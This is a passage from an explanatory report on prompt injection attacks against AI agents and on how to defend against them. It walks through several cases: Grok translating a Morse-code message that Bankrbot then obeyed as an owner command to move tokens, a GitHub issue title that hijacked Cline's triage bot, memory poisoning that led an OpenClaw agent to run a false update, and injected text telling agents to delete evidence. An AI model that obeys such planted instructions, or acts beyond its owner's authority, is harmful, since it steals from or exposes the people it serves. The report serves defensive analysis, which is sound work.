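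2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok translated the message into English in a public reply that tagged Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated the reply as a command from the wallet's owner and sent the tokens.

OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) records a transfer of 3 billion DRB tokens, worth $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that about 80% of the money was returned and the rest remained in dispute, which would leave a loss of roughly $30,000 to $40,000. Some details are uncertain because the attacker deleted the original message. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* treats the gifted token as one part of Bankr's permission system, not as the whole explanation.

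If these accounts are right, the theft combined all three kinds of privilege escalation described at the start. The gift added a permission, the translation turned a stranger's words into the owner's command, and the transfer used authority the attacker did not have. Nobody on the victim's side had to click anything. Training Grok to resist injection might not have helped, because translating a message is a normal request. The more serious fault was that Bankrbot accepted a public post as proof of the owner's consent.

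On 19 May, Bankr announced that an attacker had gained access to 14 wallets, and promised to repay any losses. MetaTrader's *Crypto AI Platform Bankr Locks Down System* (2026) reports that Yu Xian, founder of the security firm SlowMist, blamed the trust between Grok and Bankrbot and named prompt injection as part of the method. This was an early judgement by an outside expert. Yu also identified three addresses linked to the attacker that held $440,000, though that sum may include money from other sources.

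An earlier case, involving the coding agent Cline, caused no known financial loss. Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort problem reports on GitHub. An attacker put instructions in the title of a report, the bot followed them, and the attacker obtained the credentials for publishing Cline. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) relays an account that, for eight hours, anyone who installed or updated Cline also got OpenClaw, a separate AI agent with full access to the computer. There were about 4,000 downloads, but fewer computers may have been affected because one computer can download a package more than once.

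OpenClaw is ordinary software, not malware, and the attacker had also broken into a test project that invited researchers to look for flaws. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) therefore concludes that the evidence fits a security researcher's demonstration better than a criminal campaign. Developers still received software they had not asked for. The attack exploited an agent that ran by itself, so the attacker did not have to wait for someone to ask a question, as in EchoLeak.

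### Overstated or hidden?

These cases can be read as evidence that the danger is overstated. Four years after Goodside's first examples, the documented thefts are tiny by the standards of online crime. The web scans found mainly pranks and protests, and the companies reporting an increase, including Zscaler, Proofpoint and Check Point, sell protection against it. Criminals can also exploit the popularity of agents more easily by persuading people to install malware. In the ClawHavoc campaign, named by Check Point Research, attackers published 44 malicious add-ons, known as skills, for OpenClaw. Users downloaded them more than 12,500 times, and each download installed software that steals passwords. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* (2026) reports that the security company ESET found thousands of malicious skills among the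 900,000 it examined.

The known cases may instead be only the visible ones. Cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, so an emptied wallet is hard to miss. If Maria's assistant sent a contract to a stranger without mentioning it in its reply, she and her company might never connect a later leak with the email that caused it. The attacker can also remove the evidence. One tool that Proofpoint describes generates an invitation that instructs the agent to delete the hostile text after uploading the data. In the Cline case, three weeks passed between the theft of the credentials and its first visible effect.

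The lack of reported victims is therefore stronger evidence against harms that victims would notice than against hidden ones. If criminals were regularly using agents to empty bank accounts or destroy files, many victims would notice, even if they did not know the cause, so widespread attacks of that kind seem unlikely so far. Silent copying of documents could be much more common than the record suggests, but nobody has shown that it is.

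Past losses are also a poor guide to the next few years, because until recently few agents had access to much worth stealing. David C points out that researchers described SQL injection in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when databases had become a core part of many websites. He fears a similar wave of breaches if developers build language models into most applications without planning for prompt injection. That wave may not come, since developers have started on defences much earlier this time, but the comparison shows that a quiet first few years would not be unusual.

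### Agents in ordinary people's accounts

Personal agents such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse act through their users' own accounts. This changes the exposure to attack in several ways, even if the models resist injection better than older ones.

A single agent may now have access to someone's email, calendar, shopping accounts and messages at once, which can easily give it all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta. Email is especially sensitive because many services send password-reset links there. An attacker who can make an agent read and forward one of those links may take over an account that the owner never connected to the agent.

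Personal agents may also work when their users are not paying attention. Gavish (2026) notes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that some attacks may need no input from the user. Maria's employer can restrict and record what her assistant does at work, but at home she would have to choose its permissions herself.

Check Point Research regards AI browsers as the products most at risk because they act inside sessions where the user is already logged in. In one controlled test, a calendar invitation made Perplexity's Comet browser reveal a user's saved passwords. In another, researchers led an AI browser through an entire phishing scam in less than four minutes.

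Attackers can also take over an agent more slowly, through its long-term memory. Check Point's researchers sent a series of ordinary-looking Discord messages to an OpenClaw agent from an account with no special privileges. The agent gradually saved notes that made it give the sender priority over its own rules. It then ran a false "system update" that gave the researchers control of the computer, although it had refused the same command before the messages. An attacker has more time to do this to an agent that keeps its memory for months than to one whose memory is cleared each day.

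Users of the same product run much the same model and harness, so a text that works on the attacker's own account may work on thousands of others. For the same reason, the provider can fix every user's agent at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. The damage done before the fix depends on how quickly the provider notices the attack.

### What official bodies advise

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the most direct advice on which uses to avoid. David C, its technical director for platforms research, argues that prompt injection may never be fully preventable, so organisations should plan for the risk that remains after every precaution. If a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, the system may not be a good use for a language model.

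To apply this test, developers should assume the worst case, which David C describes as giving the attacker direct access to the agent's tools. Maria's company would have to ask what would happen if a stranger could search her files and send mail in her name. An attack on an assistant that only summarises newsletters might produce a misleading summary, while an attack on one that can approve payments might lose the company money.

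David C recommends relying mainly on fixed limits in ordinary software. Marking untrusted text can make attacks harder, but he advises against blocking known hostile phrases because attackers can reword them. He also advises buyers to distrust any product that promises to stop prompt injection.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has focused on measuring agent hijacking. It reports results separately for each harmful task, which can help others decide which uses are acceptable, but it does not decide this itself. A company might accept a 1% chance that an agent sends a harmless email to a stranger but not a 1% chance that it deletes the company's files.

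OWASP, a nonprofit foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first on its list for applications built on language models. SmarterArticles reports that prompt injection is also relevant to six of the ten categories in OWASP's separate Top 10 for agentic applications, and that OWASP recognises the lethal trifecta as one of the field's two main design rules. Such lists help developers find weaknesses in an agent they have decided to build, while David C's test applies earlier and may lead them not to build it.

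None of the three bodies tells people to avoid agents altogether, but David C's reasoning supports keeping them off accounts where one mistake would be serious and hard to reverse, such as a bank account or the mailbox that receives password resets. Even a model that resists 99.9% of attacks may fail against a serious one, but an agent cannot misuse an account it has no access to.

Keeping agents out of sensitive accounts has a drawback, because those accounts are often where an agent would be most useful. Someone who refuses to connect their email loses that help every day to prevent an attack that may never happen. One compromise is to give the agent a separate mailbox for bookings and deliveries, and a payment card with a low limit. Amit Banker of Zscaler, quoted by SC Media, advises against giving agents unrestricted access to payment methods and recommends human approval for every transaction.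 This should cause less approval fatigue than approving every command of a coding agent, because most people make only a few purchases a day. Spending limits would cap the loss from the $3 scam but would not stop it on their own, since Banker suspects the amount was deliberately set low enough to stay below them.

David C also recommends detailed logs, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, along with its tool calls. Attackers usually need several tries to write an injection that works, so a run of failed tool calls may warn of an attack before it succeeds. A company can keep these logs for agents it builds, but users of a personal agent depend on its provider. It is therefore much easier for OpenAI and Meta than for their customers to find out whether silent theft is happening.
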